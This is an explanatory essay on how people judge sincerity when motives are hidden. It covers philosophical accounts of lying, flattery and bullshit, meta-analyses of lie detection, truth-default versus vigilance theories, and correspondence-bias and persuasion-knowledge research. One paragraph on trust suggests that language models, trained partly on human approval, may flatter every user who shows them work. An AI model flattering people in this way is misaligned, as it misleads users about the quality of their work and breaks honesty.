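# Judging sincerity when motives cannot be verified, in people and in AI systems

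## What sincerity is and why it has to be inferred

Sincerity is a match between what a person expresses and what they believe, feel or intend. People care about it because much of what they know, and much of what they think others feel about them, comes from other people's words, and nobody can look into another mind to check them. Philosophers ask what makes an utterance sincere, psychologists study how well people spot insincerity, and economists and biologists study which signs of sincerity are hard to fake. More recently, the subject has expanded to include conversational AI systems, which praise, agree and apologise fluently.

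If you give a friend an essay you have written and she tells you it is excellent, you cannot tell whether she means it. Whether the essay is excellent, whether she thinks it is, and why she said so are separate questions. She may honestly admire a bad essay. She may wrongly think the essay is poor and still call it excellent. Or she may admire it but tell you so mainly because she wants you to read hers next week. She then has an ulterior motive, which is a reason for acting that differs from the one she shows and that she gains by hiding. If a second reader also likes the essay, you have more evidence about its quality, but very little about what your friend thinks or why she praised it.

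The usual philosophical account of sincerity comes from John Searle, who in 1969 tied each kind of speech act (something done by speaking, such as asserting or promising) to a state of mind. *Straight talk* (John Eriksson, 2009) explains that, on this account, an assertion expresses a belief, a request expresses a desire, a promise expresses an intention, and thanks express gratitude. The speech act is sincere if and only if the speaker is in that state. An insincere speaker still expresses the state. "Thanks" expresses gratitude even from someone who feels none, because the word gives a hearer some, but not conclusive, reason to expect gratitude. In the same way, your friend's verdict expresses admiration for the essay whether or not she feels any.

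Sincerity is only half of what you want from a friend's praise, because sincere praise is useless if she has judged carelessly. In *Truth and truthfulness*, Bernard Williams (2002) imagined a simple society whose members pool what they know, since each is placed to see things that others aren't. The pool is useful only if people have two dispositions, which he called Accuracy and Sincerity. Accuracy is taking care to get a belief right and to pass it on in reliable form. Sincerity is the disposition to say what one believes, and it needs some encouragement because speakers often have motives to hold back. For example, a hunter who has found prey might prefer to tell only his family.

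### Speakers who misread themselves

Searle's condition can misclassify speakers who are wrong about their own minds. Eriksson describes Michael, who mistakenly believes that he likes cherries and says so. Because he doesn't actually like them, the condition classes him as insincere, even though he is doing his best to tell the truth about himself. Sara, by contrast, believes that she dislikes vanilla ice cream but in fact likes it. She claims to love it so that the guards will let her into a factory she means to sabotage. The condition classes her as sincere, although she is trying to deceive.

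Eriksson reports a revised definition from the philosopher Michael Ridge, on which a speech act is sincere if and only if the speaker believes she is in the state that she believes the speech act expresses. The second "believes" covers speakers who misunderstand their own words. In Eriksson's example, Elvis has offended Priscilla and feels shame but no regret. He says "Sorry" because he thinks it is the word for shame. He is sincere on Ridge's account, but Priscilla takes the word in its usual sense and so misunderstands what he feels.

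Eriksson doubts that any one definition of sincerity will satisfy everybody, because people's intuitions about Michael and Sara differ, and he concludes that the word covers several conceptions. One of them, which he finds in Williams, treats sincerity at its most basic as openness. On this view, people tend to say what they believe, and insincerity takes the extra work of adjusting what they say. This view has some merit, but a spontaneous remark can still contradict what the speaker believes. A man may insist without thinking that his girlfriend is faithful while, at some level, he knows that she is not.

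Philosophers disagree about whether conscious or unconscious attitudes determine sincerity. Andreas Stokke, whose book *Lying and Insincerity* was reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, defends "shallow insincerity", the view that conscious attitudes determine it. On this view, a speaker who consciously disbelieves what she says is insincere even if some unconscious belief supports it. Elmar Unnsteinsson (2023), in *How to Express Implicit Attitudes*, argues that unconscious states can determine sincerity instead. In his example, a speaker firmly believes that a friend should have a golden bathtub for her birthday but would be ashamed to admit it. He says that a golden bathtub would be nice, and tells himself that he is only making a suggestion. Unnsteinsson holds that the hidden belief can determine what the speaker means and, because sincerity depends on the same attitude as meaning,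 whether he is sincere. Unnsteinsson derives this from two theories of meaning and does not claim that it matches common intuition, so a reader who rejects both theories can reject the conclusion.

Stokke's rule seems the better one for assigning blame, since it holds people to what they could have known they were doing. It helps less in deciding how much weight to give the praise. Suppose your friend has talked herself into liking the essay because she likes you. She is sincere by Stokke's standard, but you still learn more from her praise about the friendship than about the essay.

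Feelings also come in degrees, which a yes-or-no condition handles badly. Someone who apologises may feel a little regret and a strong wish to end the quarrel. Searle's condition requires regret but sets no minimum amount, and people who call such an apology insincere may require more regret than people who accept it. The wish to end the quarrel helps explain why the person spoke, but it does not cancel whatever regret they feel.

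### Lying, flattering and not caring

Williams defines a lie as an assertion whose content the speaker believes to be false, made with the intention of deceiving the hearer about that content. If your friend thinks the essay is dull but calls it gripping so that you will believe it is, she has lied. Philosophers have disputed nearly every part of this definition, including whether a speaker lies if she intends to say something false but accidentally says something true. In Stokke's example, a politician tells the public that a country has certain weapons. He believes it has none, but it does have them. Stokke calls this a lie, and the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews agrees. Eriksson, discussing a similar case, would say that the speaker tried to lie and failed. Both sides can call the speaker insincere, so someone judging whether praise is sincere doesn't need to decide whether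 such a statement is a lie.

Stokke would also drop the intention to deceive. His example is a witness in a *Godfather* film who denies in court that he ever knew a godfather, though everyone present knows he did. On Stokke's analysis, the witness is proposing that the court treat the denial as accepted, whatever anyone believes. The reviewer suspects that even a denial this brazen may deceive a little, for instance by making people doubt the witness's earlier statements. Similarly, a tribute at a retirement party can become the official account of a career even if everyone in the room knows it is false.

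Speakers can also mislead with the truth. Williams imagines a woman who tells you that someone has been opening your mail. You take her to mean someone else, but she opened it herself. She didn't lie. She relied on an implicature, a conclusion that hearers draw from a speaker's choice of one remark over another. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a test for distinguishing what a speaker implies from what she states: she can cancel an implicature without contradicting herself. "I have to work", said in answer to an invitation, suggests a refusal, but the speaker can add that she may come anyway. Your friend could mislead you in the same way if she disliked your essay, told you truthfully that she had never read anything quite like it, and let you take that as praise.

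Some moralists have put great weight on the distinction between lying and misleading. Thomas Aquinas held that every lie is wrong, even to save someone in danger, but allowed the speaker to mask the truth cleverly. Bernard Williams thought that this makes a fetish of assertion. Hearers always rely on more than the literal content of a remark. If a woman tells you "Someone has been opening your mail" and you discover that she opened it herself, you have good reason not to trust her again. His point seems right for judging sincerity, because a speaker can say only what is literally true and still be trying to plant a false belief.

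A white lie is a lie told out of kindness or courtesy, usually about something small. For example, a friend who thinks your essay is weak might call it lovely because they know you have had a bad month. Williams mentions a story, which he is not sure is true, that people in some places give strangers encouraging directions instead of correct ones. He points out that such a custom could last only if enough strangers fail to understand it, or if people stop hearing the directions as assertions and take them as good wishes. Praise can change in the same way. If everybody in a circle calls every essay lovely, the word gradually stops expressing a judgment, and an outsider who takes it as one will be misled without anyone intending it.

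Flattery is praise meant to please, usually in the hope of some advantage. Because the motive makes it flattery, the praise can be true and the flatterer can believe it. A student who tells a professor that her book is superb, the week before asking her for a reference, may well believe it. Learning that praise was flattery therefore removes one reason to believe it, but doesn't settle whether it was accurate.

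Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* uses the word for talk produced with indifference to how things are. Honest speakers and liars both pay attention to the truth, since a liar has to think he knows it in order to steer the hearer away from it. The bullshitter does not care whether his statements are true or false, and he hides that indifference. His statements may be true, but Frankfurt compares them to a counterfeit, which can be an exact copy and is still wrong because of how it was made. One of his examples, which he first introduces as humbug, is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about the nation's divinely guided founders. The orator wants the audience to think of him as a patriot and is not trying to change anyone's beliefs about history.

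Frankfurt expects bullshit wherever people have to speak about things they do not know. A friend who has only skimmed two pages of the essay but has to say something is in that position when she tells you that the argument is subtle. Stokke defines the bullshitter slightly differently, as someone who lacks concern for the question under discussion, so a person who says only true things can qualify if she does not care whether they answer it. The difference between bullshitting and lying matters to the hearer. If you found out that your friend had lied, you would at least know that she thought the essay poor, but finding out that she had been bullshitting would tell you nothing new about the essay.

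### Why motives stay hidden

A friend might praise your essay because she admires it, wants to spare your feelings, hopes for praise in return, or hasn't read it and wants to change the subject. Seeing more of her behaviour helps less than you might expect, because most of it also fits several motives. For example, a detailed compliment can come from an admirer or a careful flatterer.

Asking her whether she really means it doesn't settle much either. Her answer is another statement open to the same doubt, and she may not know. Frankfurt sees nothing in theory or experience to show that the truth about oneself is the easiest truth to know. He also suggests that sincerity itself is bullshit, insofar as people's natures are as unstable as he thinks. That goes too far for ordinary cases, since a reader can usually tell whether an essay bored her, but it is much more plausible about motives.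 A person who is both fond of a friend and hoping for a favour cannot directly observe which of the two made her speak. People may also try to influence others without noticing. Unnsteinsson cites research in which professionals spoke in a lower voice when giving expert advice than when giving directions, apparently without being aware of it, and listeners tend to hear a lower voice as more authoritative. He grants that the finding can be interpreted in other ways.

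Imitation also makes sincerity hard to judge. Williams observes that an insincere speaker does, up to a point, just what a sincere one does, and says the same sentence in the same manner. The deception works only if it resembles the real thing. Whenever hearers treat something as a mark of sincerity, such as a steady gaze or a small criticism before the praise, anyone who gains by seeming sincere has a reason to copy it. Unlike the clouds a forecaster studies, people adjust their behaviour to fool those who watch them. The signs that stay useful are the ones that an insincere person would find too difficult to produce or would lose too much by producing.

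All of this rules out proof, but some judgements are still better than others. You could find out what your friend said about the essay to other people, or recall whether she has ever told you that something you wrote was bad. Such evidence changes the odds that she meant it, but it bears much more directly on what she believes than on why she spoke, and her motive usually remains the most doubtful part.

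### Trust, reliance and machines that give praise

People act on such odds through reliance or trust, which are easy to confuse. Reliance is acting on the expectation that someone or something will perform, with no further attitude towards it. You rely on a spell-checker, and you may rely in the same way on a proofreader whose firm would dismiss him for careless work. Trust is reliance that also expects goodwill or commitment, so a failure can count as betrayal. You are annoyed when a spell-checker misses an error, but you may feel betrayed if you learn that a friend praised your essay in order to get something, even if the essay was good. Williams helps to explain why people need both reliance and trust. A hearer can rely on a speaker's interest in telling the truth when the speaker plainly has one. In other cases hearers need speakers who value Sincerity for its own sake, and counting on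 speakers to do so already involves trusting them.

Now suppose the praise comes from a language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude. A language model is a computer program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict which words come next, and its developers then train it further to hold conversations. Philosophers disagree about whether such a program has beliefs, and on Searle's condition a speaker without beliefs could not sincerely assert anything. Even if the program has no motives, the company that made it may have an interest in the praise, because it may earn more if users enjoy talking to the program. Part of the training may also reward answers that people approve of, and people often approve of praise. You share no past with the program beyond whatever record it keeps of earlier conversations, so you have little of the history that helps you read a friend. The same model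 also talks to many people at once, in identical copies, so if it tends to flatter, it may flatter all of them. But a researcher can also give it the same essay several hundred times and compare the answers, which would be impractical with a friend.

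## How well people tell honest statements from lies

People who judge on the spot whether a stranger is lying are right about 54% of the time on average, only slightly better than a coin toss. This commonly cited figure comes from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), a meta-analysis that pooled results from 206 documents, in which 24,483 people judged statements by 4,435 speakers. In a typical experiment, about 40 judges each heard 16 strangers speak for just under a minute, usually on video with sound, and called each statement true or a lie. The judges had no polygraph, training or chance to look anything up. Across the studies, judges correctly classified 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies.

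The judges did better on truths because they tended to believe people, calling about 56% of all statements true. More suspicion would not have made them better judges, because in experiments where judges caught more lies, they also tended to reject more truths. Most of the difference between experiments came from how suspicious the judges were.

Bond and DePaulo looked for people or conditions that would do much better than average, and mostly failed to find them. The best group of judges averaged 73% correct and the worst 31%, but these extreme results came from small experiments and seem to be due to chance. In 20 direct comparisons, people whose jobs expose them to lies, such as police officers, psychiatrists and auditors, did no better than anyone else. People do have a real ability to detect lies, and judges differ so little from one another that, relative to that spread, their edge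 over chance is larger than about 60% of the effects social psychologists study. But an edge of four percentage points is little help in deciding whether to believe a particular statement.

### How the number of liars changes the result

Nearly all of these experiments used equal numbers of truths and lies. But when people record their own lies in everyday life, lies make up about 7% of what they communicate, and a few prolific liars tell most of them. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data with this mismatch in mind.

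Suppose that judges hear 1,000 statements and still correctly identify 61% of truths and 47% of lies. If 500 of the statements are true, they correctly identify 305 truths and 235 lies, an overall accuracy of 54%. If 900 are true, they correctly identify 549 truths and 47 lies, an overall accuracy of 59.6%. Accuracy rises with no change in the judges' skill because more of the statements are truths, which they judge more accurately than lies.

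The judges' accusations become much less reliable, however, when 900 of 1,000 statements are true. They correctly identify 47 of the 100 lies, but they also call 351 of the true statements lies. Of the 398 statements they call lies, only 47, or about 12%, are lies. Since 10% of all the statements are lies, a statement the judges call a lie is only slightly more likely to be one than a statement picked at random.

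| Statements that are true | Judgements that are correct | "Lie" verdicts that are correct | "True" verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 55% | 54% |
| 90% | 59.6% | 12% | 91% |
| 10% | 48.4% | 92% | 11% |

Someone who believed all 1,000 statements would be right 900 times in the second case, well above 596, but she would miss all 100 lies. Missing them would do little harm if they were kind words about essays, but a lot if they were requests to move her savings to a new account.

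The calculation assumes that people are equally suspicious everywhere. Bond and DePaulo doubt this, because people have some idea of where lying is common, and liars who can choose will look for places where others are trusting. Experimenters also make participants judge every statement. In ordinary conversation, where no verdict is required, people probably make far fewer false accusations than the table shows and miss more lies.

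### Belief by default or constant checking

In *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine (2014) proposes that people habitually believe what others tell them, which is sensible if most people are honest. In his account, a hearer starts by believing the speaker without considering whether the speaker is honest. Something may then act as a trigger: she notices that the speaker has a reason to lie, the story contradicts itself or facts she knows, the speaker looks shifty, or somebody warns her. If the trigger is strong enough, she becomes suspicious and searches her memory or looks elsewhere for evidence. If she finds enough, she concludes that the speaker lied. Otherwise, she may return to believing the speaker or stay suspicious.

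Suppose a friend calls your essay excellent, and you do not wonder whether she means it. A week later you see the printout on her desk, with only the first two pages creased. You ask what she thought of the ending, and she praises a scene that you cut before you gave her the essay. The printout triggered your suspicion, and her answer is good evidence that she did not read to the end, though she may still have liked the part she read.

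In IAI's *When to believe lies*, Levine defends the default of believing others. He argues that assessing all the information people receive would be an unthinkable burden, and that people are typically honest unless they have a specific reason to deceive.

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) propose in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people have mental mechanisms that check what others tell them, and that these start working as soon as someone speaks. Without such checks, hearers would be easy to exploit, because a speaker's interests rarely match theirs exactly. Some checks concern whether the speaker knows about the subject and means well, while others concern the content. Checking content takes little extra effort, because understanding a remark already brings to mind related beliefs that it might contradict. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that he is 22. You know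 that medical training takes years, so you have to doubt either Lucy or your belief about Gil.

They compare this to walking down a crowded street, where people trust one another not to collide but still keep track of where others are going, mostly without noticing. They argue that people likewise could not trust one another in conversation unless they were also watching one another.

They also raise what seems to me the most serious objection to a default of belief, that a hearer who was not monitoring at all could not recognise a trigger for suspicion. Someone who shares Levine's view could reply that people can notice a contradiction without constantly watching for lies, just as they can notice a bang without listening for one. That reply works for glaring contradictions but less well for faint signs, such as a compliment slightly too warm for the person giving it.

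Studies of young children give some support to the idea that people are vigilant about what others tell them. Sperber and colleagues cite experiments in which 16-month-olds noticed when someone used a familiar word wrongly, and three-year-olds preferred informants who were kind and had been accurate before. By four, children could predict that a dishonest informant would say something false. The ability to check what others say therefore appears early, but the experiments don't show whether people always use it.

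Both sides can cite experiments. Clare (2019), in *Documenting the Truth-Default*, reports that people seldom assess honesty unless prompted, as Levine's theory predicts. But Sperber and colleagues expect most vigilance to be unconscious, so they would not expect people to report it either.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that people cannot understand a statement without at first accepting it. He and his colleagues asked participants to learn supposed Hopi words from sentences such as "A Monishna is a star". A signal after each sentence showed whether it was true or false, and sometimes the experimenters distracted participants during the signal. Participants later tended to remember false sentences as true if they had been distracted during the signal, as Gilbert expected if people accept a statement first and need extra effort to reject it.

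Sperber and colleagues object that participants in Gilbert's experiment had no reason to care what a Monishna was. Learning that it is not a star tells you nothing useful, whereas learning that "Patrick is a good father" is false tells you a good deal about Patrick. When Uri Hasson and colleagues repeated the procedure with statements that are informative when false, they no longer found automatic acceptance. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, varied how plausible the statements were. When the statements were plausible, participants more often mistook false ones for true, as in Gilbert's experiment; when they were implausible, participants more often mistook true ones for false. *Plausibility matters* (Vorms, Harris and colleagues, 2022) points out that Gilbert's account leaves no role for plausibility in initial belief.

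Gilbert's view still has defenders. *Belief*, a philosophical paper, for example, cites evidence that people who take in information while mentally overloaded later reason from it as they would from any other belief. I find the plausibility results hard to reconcile with a strict version of Gilbert's account, but they are weaker evidence against Levine's theory. His theory is about whether people suspect a lie, and you can notice that a claim is unlikely without suspecting one.

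A better test of the two theories would change the speaker's reliability, or her interest in being believed, by an amount too small to make anyone suspicious, and measure how firmly people believed her without asking them about lies. On Levine's theory, belief should hold steady until a trigger is strong enough to raise suspicion. If Sperber and colleagues are right, belief should weaken a little with each change, and distracting people should reduce the effect. The experimenters would have to define a trigger in advance. Otherwise, a supporter of Levine could call any sign that weakened belief a trigger, and no result could count against the theory.

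A third account, called adaptive, is that people give most weight to whatever information seems most useful. When nothing about the speaker helps, they fall back on what they know of the situation. Levine and Street (2024) compare this account with truth-default theory in *Lie–truth judgments*. In one experiment, participants learned how often each of four cues accompanied true statements, and were then told either that most people would lie or that most would tell the truth. They followed this general information when the cues were useless, and made little or no use of it when the cues were good. Levine and Street accept that the two accounts make many of the same predictions about behaviour, which is one reason the dispute has been hard to settle.

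The theories also differ about why speakers are honest. Levine holds that people mostly tell the truth because they have no reason to lie. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, argues that they are honest largely because hearers check what they say. On Sperber's account, the share of true statements, 90% in the arithmetic above, would fall if hearers stopped checking, because lies would succeed more often.

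### Why demeanour gives so little away

Looking shifty is one of Levine's triggers, but it is poor evidence of lying. Levine (2018) notes that people all over the world believe that liars avoid eye contact. Researchers have examined 158 possible signs of lying. Most had no connection with lying, and the rest were generally weak signs.

Hartwig (2011), in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail*, used four meta-analyses to test whether judges fail because they watch for the wrong signs or because there are hardly any good signs to watch for. The first examined how 66 kinds of behaviour related to judges' verdicts across 153 groups. Judges were much more likely to suspect speakers who seemed incompetent, with a correlation of .59 (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one). The later analyses found that the behaviour that made judges suspicious overlapped a good deal with the behaviour that actually went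 with lying, so people's intuitions are less mistaken than their stated beliefs about eye contact would suggest. Judges fail mainly because liars and honest speakers behave so similarly, so teaching people better signs can help only a little.

In Bond and DePaulo's comparisons, judges who watched a speaker on silent video were right about whether the speaker was lying 50.5% of the time, which is close to guessing. Those who only heard the speaker were right 53.0% of the time, and those who had both sound and picture 54.0%. In experiments that compared the two directly, judges also did better reading a transcript than watching silent video. The few signs of lying that people can detect seem to be mostly in what speakers say and how they sound.

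Demeanour can also count against honest people. People watching silent video believed 54% of statements from speakers who had no special reason to care about being believed, but only 47% from speakers who did. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people who fear disbelief look like the popular picture of a liar, whether or not they are lying. A friend who is anxious for you to believe her praise may therefore look insincere. American courts nevertheless instruct jurors to consider a witness's demeanour.

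### What works better

Bond and DePaulo describe research in which people recalled how they had discovered a lie in everyday life. They had usually learned of it from physical evidence or other people, days, weeks or even months later, and they rarely mentioned how the liar had behaved at the time. The 54% accuracy rate therefore measures how well people judge a stranger on the spot, not how often they eventually discover lies.

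Knowing the speaker improves accuracy only slightly. Judges who had already seen a speaker were right 55.9% of the time, against 52.3% for judges who had not. Familiarity also makes people more likely to believe a speaker, and so does conversation. People judged 65% of statements true when they were talking to the speaker themselves, but about 56% when they were watching the speaker talk to someone else. Bond and DePaulo think people are reluctant to imply that someone they are dealing with is a liar. Lies are slightly easier to detect when the speaker hasn't prepared, which is a modest reason to ask unexpected questions.

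It is more useful to listen for claims you can check. If a friend says she loved your essay, you can't look that up, but if she adds that she sent it to her editor, you can ask the editor. A false claim can still be an honest mistake, since her email may have gone astray if the editor never received the essay. A message telling someone else that she couldn't get through it would be much better evidence of insincerity, because it bears on what she thought.

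When a statement can't be checked, people may judge it better by using fewer cues. Bruno Verschuere and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, ran nine studies with handwritten statements, transcripts, and recorded and live interviews. Judges who could use any cue performed at chance, while those told to consider only how detailed a statement was could consistently tell lies from truths. This fits Hartwig's explanation, since if most cues are nearly worthless, adding them to a good one mainly adds noise.

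I would be cautious about using detail to judge honesty outside such studies. It works better for accounts of events, where honest speakers can draw on memories and liars have to invent, than for opinions, where it works much less well. A friend who honestly liked your essay may say only "I liked it", while a flatterer can quote your best paragraph back to you. Such detail is stronger evidence that someone read the essay than that they admired it. Liars can also learn to prepare more detail.

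### Belief without motive

To score judges' answers, experimenters must know whether each speaker was lying, and they often know because they told the speaker to lie or to tell the truth. In such experiments, liars and honest speakers talk for much the same reason, that they were instructed to, so judges have no hidden motive to find. Bond and DePaulo list this among the weaknesses of the research, because judges learn nothing about what a speaker stands to gain, which people outside the laboratory do consider. Jurors, for example, give less weight to an expert witness when they learn that the expert was paid.

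The meta-analysis also leaves out studies in which people judged feelings or knew the speaker. Judging a friend's praise usually involves judging the feelings of someone you know. And if a student praised a professor's book because she wanted a reference, but meant what she said, a judge in one of these experiments who called her honest would be marked correct even without noticing the flattery.

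## How people infer the motive behind praise, agreement and kindness

When someone praises you because her job, good manners or the occasion requires it, you learn little about what she thinks. People often know this but still partly believe the praise is sincere. Psychologists call this the correspondence bias, the tendency to infer a person's character or attitudes from behaviour that her situation alone could explain. Most of the evidence for it comes from studies of political essays rather than compliments, because an experimenter can easily tell a writer which side to take.

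### Assigned opinions

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students at Duke University a short exam answer about Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly by another student. The exam question printed above it told the writer to criticise Castro's Cuba, defend it, or choose between the two. Participants then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him). A second experiment, with 97 students, used the opening statement of a college debater who had either picked his side or taken the one his team's adviser gave him.

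| Average estimate of the writer's attitude | Defends Castro | Criticises Castro |
|---|---|---|
| Exam answer, writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 |
| Exam answer, writer had no choice | 44.1 | 22.9 |
| Debate speech, writer chose the side | 57.7 | 22.9 |
| Debate speech, writer had no choice | 41.3 | 23.7 |

Participants rated writers assigned to opposite sides 21 points apart in the first experiment and almost 18 in the second, about half the gap between writers who chose their sides. They therefore allowed for the assignment, but not fully. If they had thought an assigned essay revealed nothing about its writer's attitude, they would have given both groups of assigned writers the same score, probably close to the attitude of an average student.

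Freedom to choose mattered most when the opinion was unusual. Few of the students supported Castro. In the second experiment, they thought a debater who chose to defend him was 16 points more favourable to him than one who had to, but having a choice changed their estimate of a critic's view by less than a point. The first experiment did not clearly show this difference. If it holds for praise, a speaker's freedom to stay silent matters little when nearly everyone would have praised the work.

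Jones and Harris wondered whether some participants had missed the instructions, but those in the second experiment who read an assigned defence of Castro rated the debater's freedom at only 2.08, where 7 meant complete freedom. Making participants write an assigned speech of their own beforehand did not reliably change their estimates of the debater's attitude. Participants may also have thought that only someone with some sympathy for Castro could have come up with the arguments. In a third experiment, 125 men heard taped speeches for or against racial segregation and learned that the speaker had a list of ready-made arguments. They still thought that speakers assigned to defend segregation favoured it more than speakers assigned to attack it.

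Participants disagreed with one another most about writers who had to defend Castro. Some took the essay at face value and others almost ignored it. In the second experiment, participants' own attitudes to Castro had a correlation of .93 with those they attributed to such a writer. Only seven people were in that group, and the correlation disappeared among participants who had first written a pro-Castro speech themselves. Still, it is plausible that people rely on their own opinions when the evidence conflicts. Someone who can't tell whether a friend meant a compliment about her essay may decide based on whether she thinks the essay is good, even though her friend may not share her opinion.

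By 1995, psychologists had shown dozens of times that people attribute behavior to character even when the situation could explain it. In *The Correspondence Bias*, Gilbert and Malone (1995) argue that psychologists had not agreed on the cause because there are several. Suppose a manager asks someone to give a speech for a retiring colleague. You may not know about the request, or you may underestimate how hard it was to refuse. You may hear routine phrases as warm because you expect warmth at a farewell. Or you may first conclude that the speaker adores her colleague, then remember the request and adjust too little.

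The experiments may also push people towards the inference. In *The Perceived Value of Constrained Behavior*, most participants said that an assigned essay was not useful for judging its writer, but then judged the writer as though it was. They had to give an estimate and had little else to base it on. They may also have had a social reason not to discount the essay, since a second experiment found that people thought better of a judge who attributed a fairly extreme attitude to the writer than of one who discounted it. The size of the effect in the Castro studies is therefore a poor guide to everyday life, where people can decline to guess. However, Christopher Bauman and Linda Skitka found the bias in a majority of American adults, so it isn't limited to students.

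### When the inference is reasonable

An assigned essay can be evidence of what its writer thinks, depending on how the assignment worked. Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to calculate what a judge should conclude:

P(attitude | essay, circumstances) = P(attitude) × [P(circumstances | attitude) ÷ P(circumstances)] × [P(essay | attitude, circumstances) ÷ P(essay | circumstances)]

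P means "the probability of" and the vertical bar means "given". The formula multiplies how common the attitude is by two ratios. The first is 1 if whoever assigned the sides ignored what the writers thought. The second is 1 if a writer with this attitude was as likely as the average writer to produce this essay under the same orders. The essay reveals nothing about the writer's attitude only when both ratios are 1. The first ratio changes if a debate adviser gives people the sides they find easiest, and the second changes if writers make less effort when they disagree with their side.

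Observers expect a writer who is told what position to take to end up between that position and his own view. In Jennings's model, the expected position of the essay is a(1 − s) + ps, where a is the writer's attitude, p is the position he has to take, and s is the strength of the pressure, from 0 (none) to 1 (irresistible). Suppose the instruction is to support something at +2, with a pressure of 0.5. An opponent at −2 should then write a neutral essay, at 0, while a supporter at +2 should write one at +2. An essay at +2 therefore suggests that the writer is a supporter, even though he did not choose which side to argue.

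The model also explains why faint praise can suggest a low opinion. When the pressure to write at +2 is strong (0.75), an essay at +3 implies an attitude of +2.16, but one at +1 implies −0.72. When the pressure is weak (0.25), the essay at +1 implies +0.56. Similarly, "She was always punctual" is mildly kind when a colleague volunteers it but rather unkind in a retirement speech, where praise is expected. Jones and Harris found a similar effect in their second experiment. Participants judged debaters who argued both sides to be more favourable to Castro if they had been ordered to criticise him than if they had been ordered to defend him.

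Jennings tested the model on 127 students, using their own reports of how extreme an essay was and how it compared with what the professor had requested. The students put the average writer of an opposing essay at −0.56 and of a supporting essay at 1.16, and the model gave −0.50 and 1.21. Jennings tried several values for the pressure and kept the one that fitted best, so the close match is weaker evidence for the model than it appears. It still suggests that people reason consistently from their assumptions.

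Observers seem to underestimate how wholeheartedly people can argue for an assigned side. When participants judge essays that other people actually wrote under instruction, they rate the writers' views as closer to the essays than the writers do. If people can be just as wholehearted in giving expected compliments, a warm retirement speech is weaker evidence of affection than it seems.

Some studies find less correspondence bias in East Asia than in the United States, and others find no difference. Jennings suggests that the results differ partly because participants in different countries start with different beliefs about what most people think. That explanation is speculative because the original studies did not measure those beliefs.

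### What suspicion changes

When people know that a writer was told which view to argue, they infer less strongly that he holds it, but if they suspect a hidden motive, they may not draw that inference at all. In 1990, Steven Fein, James Hilton and Dale Miller told some participants that a student had been told which view to argue in an essay, and told others that he might have written it to please a professor. The first group inferred that he believed what he had written, much as participants had in the Castro experiments, while the second resisted that inference. A second study had the same result when the suspected motive was to avoid an unwanted job. A third showed that suspicion had not simply made people unwilling to judge anyone's character.

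This is puzzling if people merely subtract the effect of the situation from the behaviour. An order is enough to explain the essay, whereas a student who might want to please his professor might also agree with the professor. If anything, the order should make people more cautious than the possible wish to please.

In experiments that Hilton, Fein and Miller published in 1993, suspicious participants deliberated about why a person had acted, and drew strong conclusions if they learned something that made the other explanations less plausible. Fein's 1996 studies also linked suspicion to more thought about causes. Suppose you suspect that your friend praised your essay because she wants you to read hers. If you then learn that she recommended your essay to a stranger months before she began writing her own, you can reasonably become more confident that she liked it.

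Glenn Reeder has since suggested that observers explain deliberate behaviour by looking for a specific motive and judging character from it, rather than by dividing responsibility between the person and the situation. This would help explain the 1990 results. Learning that the debater was following his adviser's instructions tells observers little about his character, so the speech can still seem to reveal something about him. But if they learn that he wants to please the professor, they have reason to see him as an ingratiator instead of a sincere believer.

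These studies are limited because the experimenters gave participants a reason to be suspicious. Participants who read that a professor's approval was at stake could probably guess why the story included that detail. Outside the laboratory, people have to notice for themselves that a compliment came just before a request. The studies are therefore better evidence of how people respond once they are suspicious than of how often they become suspicious.

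Suspicion can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. In three studies from 1994, Fein and Hilton made participants suspicious of someone through the circumstances surrounding his behaviour rather than the behaviour itself. Participants tended to see him more negatively even when they weren't convinced that an ulterior motive had affected what he did, especially when they thought his actions or motives could affect them.

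Suspecting an ulterior motive justifies some loss of esteem. If you think there is a one in five chance that a colleague is being kind to get your vote, it is reasonable to like him a little less than if you were sure he was simply kind. If you later rule that motive out, your opinion of him should recover. But an innocent colleague can do little to help you rule it out, because a schemer could also deny wanting your vote.

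### Knowing how persuasion works

People often become suspicious because they know something about how others try to influence them. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, criticized theories of persuasion for ignoring what people know about the goals and tactics of those trying to persuade them. In their model, buyers and sellers both pursue goals, and buyers use their persuasion knowledge to judge the product and the seller and to cope with the attempt to persuade them. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe this knowledge as familiarity with common marketing tactics and assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve with them.

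People interpret a remark differently once they recognise it as a tactic. When a shop assistant tells you that a coat suits you, you may take it as a friendly opinion until you remember that she earns a commission, which gives her another reason to say it.

Knowledge of persuasion tactics is useful only if it comes to mind in time. In *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, Campbell and Kirmani (2000) ran several experiments on how its use depends on how readily an ulterior motive comes to mind and how much attention the judge has to spare. When the motive came to mind easily, both busy customers and observers with no other task used it to evaluate a salesperson. When it was less obvious, the busy customers were less likely to think of it and rated the salesperson as more sincere than the observers did. A shopper who is complimented while comparing two coats and working out what they can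 afford may therefore not consider the salesperson's commission.

People also differ in how alert they are to manipulation. *Vigilant Against Manipulation* distinguishes prevention-focused people, who mainly want to avoid losses, from promotion-focused people, who mainly pursue gains. Prevention-focused people evaluated a brand less favorably than promotion-focused people did, but only when a message hinted at manipulation without making it obvious. Promotion-focused people who were prompted to be suspicious reacted similarly to the prevention-focused group. Whether a person notices a motive may therefore depend more on what she is paying attention to than on how much she knows.

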